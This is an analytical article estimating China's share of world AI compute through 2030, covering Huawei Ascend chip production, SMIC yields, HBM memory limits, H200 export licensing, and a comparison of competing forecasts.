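Suppose China has 10% of the world's AI compute and gets 5% of new compute. If the world total doubles every year, China's share falls to 7.5% after one year and 5.2% by 2030. If the total triples in the first year instead, China's share falls to 6.7% that year.

### From chip design to finished chip

Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chipmakers produce, so its supply chain largely determines how much China can make for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and a factory prints the processor dies on silicon wafers. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant joins the two. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

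Export controls keep SMIC, China's main manufacturer of AI chips, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects it to remain at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process or older until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

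SMIC has fewer problems with production volume. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that it would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative, and it excludes the factories Huawei is building for itself.

How many chips those wafers produce depends on yield, the share of dies that work. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls exponentially as area increases. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of:

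0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

The same formula helps explain a change in Huawei's designs. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, new in 2026, has two of about 400. In this example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, and more of them fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 60 good dies instead of about 20. At 80,000 wafers a month, SMIC could then make enough dies for nearly 30 million Ascend 950s a year if it made nothing else.

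The smaller Ascend 950 is also slower, with about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C is usually rated at about 0.77 of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests this decline could mean that Chinese factories are struggling and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield. Both explanations can be true, since large dies were more practical while Huawei could still get them from TSMC.

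### Why memory limits output now

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, China had obtained about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect.

CXMT, China's main memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei would have enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited. The memory shortage would therefore limit production to about a twentieth of that number.

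They concluded that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates the year's output at about 1.5 million, which matches Huawei's expectation as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. The figures in the last column use Epoch's conversion method for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM | about 380,000 |
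| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled foreign HBM | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Huawei got around the shortage by designing half of these chips to work without HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Patel and colleagues considered this option but thought such memory was too slow for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads its input and memory speed matters less.

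Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM has been closer. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch estimates enough for 240,000. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips still depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

Epoch estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, and at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

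### Why chip speed may become the tighter limit by 2028

CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It split Nvidia's lead into how much more usable memory Nvidia has and how much more compute it gets from each gigabyte:

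2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's lead in memory supply shrinks to about a seventh of its size as Chinese factories expand and improve their yields. Its lead in compute per gigabyte more than triples as Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin. By 2028, extra memory would help Huawei less than it does now, because each gigabyte would go into a chip much slower than Nvidia's.

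On these figures, memory supply is still a slightly larger problem than chip speed in 2028, at 11 against 9. Chip speed becomes the larger problem only if China's memory supply keeps catching up. The balance also depends on how much memory Rubin Ultra, which doesn't exist yet, will have. Epoch assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte, and a chip with more memory would provide less compute per gigabyte.

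With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than its total for 2026, because the 2028 figure excludes the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Smuggled HBM will probably add to the 2028 total. Epoch tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories and makes about 11 million H100e, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, China would need 8 million H100e in 2028 to keep its 10% share.

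Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a package with more parts can fail in more ways. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will nearly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

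Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 while using much older equipment. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that its first stacked chip has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power.

Stacking is much harder with large AI chips, because both layers have to work and fewer large dies do. In Epoch's example, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of stacked pairs would (0.7 × 0.7). Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, so about 1% of pairs would (0.12 × 0.12). LogicFolding is unlikely to raise China's share of world compute before 2030, because the first stacked Ascend is due that year and Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips from 2028, using a much denser process.

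In Epoch's most optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM, measured in wafers, as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. If Huawei still made 80% of the Chinese total, that total would be 15 to 23 million. China would need 32 million to keep a 10% share of the world's stock if that stock doubled every year, so it would still have to import or smuggle at least 9 million.

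### US and Chinese policy on the H200 and later chips

China could make up the difference most quickly by buying from Nvidia. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has better memory. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip previously approved for China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump had declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip designed for China.

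In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Chinese buyers must have export compliance procedures, including checks on their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China can import at most half as many chips as US customers buy, and the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

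The US government then licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee count cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If all 879,000 were as fast as an H200, they would have increased the compute that Chinese companies own by more than 40%.

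In July a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

By then China was the one limiting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was issuing import licences case by case and that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them. In November about 600,000 H200s were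 reportedly in storage there. At 700 watts each, the rating of an H100, the chips alone would need 420 megawatts.

These stored chips complicate any count of China's compute. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster note, so by that definition the chips are already in China. But they are not in use, and the companies that ordered them can't move them to their mainland data centres.

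On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Chinese sales were under heightened scrutiny at the time.

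Two days later, the new US rule on remote access took effect. It also gives factories and packaging firms that work for designers without US approval fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. This could make it harder for Huawei to get dies from TSMC through intermediaries again.

China's restrictions on the H200 weaken one of the Council on Foreign Relations' arguments. In December 2025 the Council wrote that Beijing was almost certainly refusing to import H20s as a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. Washington then offered the H200, a much better chip, and Beijing blocked most of those too. Beijing may still be bargaining for Blackwells, but its actions fit better with a policy of guaranteeing customers for Chinese chipmakers, even if developers lack compute in the meantime.

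### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study of chip smuggling, expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The 320,000 figure is about as much compute as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to hold. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of China's new compute and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascend chips manufactured abroad for Huawei through intermediaries.

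A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so his total comes to about 800,000 H100e. The figure for H200s sold is based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip.

| Source of compute | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Evidence by late 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s | 480,000 | 80,000–96,000 sold |
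| Huawei Ascends | 200,000 | about 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | unknown |
| Total | 800,000 | at least 960,000 |

The total is within his range of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e unless the unknown row is very large, but the mix is almost the reverse of what he expected. He was right that HBM would limit the number of 910Cs. The forecast was wrong about Huawei mainly because the company made so many chips without HBM and still had foreign memory in stock, and wrong about the H200 because Beijing blocked most imports.

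The reports on H200s are hard to reconcile. At the same assumed prices, 600,000 chips would cost $15 to $18 billion, six or seven times Nvidia's sales for the quarter, and few had been exported before then. Either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number is too high.

These figures imply that China's share would be roughly 7% or 8% at the end of 2026. Chinese companies started the year with about 2 million H100e. Huawei and the other Chinese makers would add about 1.1 million, H200s up to 0.1 million, and smuggling about 0.5 million if it continued at its 2025 rate, for a total of about 3.7 million. Nvidia's and China's output would bring the world total to at least 44 million, and chips from Google, Amazon and others could raise it to 50 million or more. If Beijing let in all 600,000 stored H200s, China's share would rise by just over one percentage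 point.

### The opposing forecasts and their assumptions

The published forecasts seem to contradict one another, but most of them answer different questions.

| Forecast | Result | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 | Huawei's chip numbers roughly double each year while Nvidia's chips improve much faster |
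| Epoch AI | Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 | Huawei has only Chinese HBM |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 | memory is unlimited |
| Europe 2031 | China has 15% of world AI capacity by 2031 | capacity means electrical power |
| Wu Hequan | China has 30% of world computing by 2030 | computing includes far more than AI chips |

The Council on Foreign Relations figures come from the higher of its two scenarios, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. IDC counted 812,000 for 2025, almost exactly what the scenario assumed. For 2026, Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between the council's two scenarios. The council's conclusion doesn't depend much on which estimate is right, because it calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei with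 less than half of Nvidia's output.

The council and Epoch compare one Chinese company with one American company, so their percentages aren't national shares. The percentages also exclude imported and smuggled chips and those from other Chinese makers, which together make about a quarter as much as Huawei. The council also estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Probably about 100,000 had been sold by late October.

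SemiAnalysis's figure of 5 million 910Cs is an estimate of what Chinese factories could make if memory were not a constraint. At the usual conversion factor, that is about 3.9 million H100e, enough alone to hold China's share at 10% in 2026 even if the world's stock nearly tripled. SemiAnalysis expected fewer than 300,000 chips if Huawei had to rely on CXMT for memory. If China solves its HBM problem soon, its share would therefore probably be much higher than Epoch's forecast implies.

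Europe 2031 expects China's share to rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It measures capacity in gigawatts, but China now gets only about 0.4 times as much compute from a gigawatt as the rest of the world. If that ratio stayed the same, its share of compute in 2031 would be:

(15 × 0.4) ÷ (15 × 0.4 + 85) ≈ 6.6%

China could therefore have a 15% share of power and a share of compute well below 10%. Europe 2031 also forecasts that growth in the world's AI capacity will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. Slower growth would make it easier for China to hold its share, because each year's new chips would be a smaller part of the total.

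Wu Hequan predicts that China's share of all computing will rise from 21% in 2026 to 30% in 2030, which would require Chinese capacity to grow about 9% a year faster than the world's. AI chips are becoming a larger part of the total, so the forecast increasingly depends on China's share of AI computing rising far above 10%. If that share were 10% in 2030 and AI made up 30% of world computing, China would need 39% of all other computing to reach 30% overall. If AI made up 60%, China would need 60% of the rest.

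Recent Chinese growth figures give his forecast some support. Li quotes CAICT's chief engineer as saying that China's AI computing capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026. If China's capacity kept growing at that rate, about 2.8-fold a year, it would easily outpace world capacity that doubled each year. But part of the increase probably came from better counting in late 2025, and Huawei's limited memory supply makes such growth hard to repeat.

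Forecasts of Chinese demand are even higher. Li also reports a prediction by China Telecom's research institute that the country's annual token use will rise from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030. The article calls this nearly tenfold growth a year, but the two totals imply about 4.3-fold. Such demand would give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy every chip they could get, and Beijing would give up more by keeping foreign chips out.
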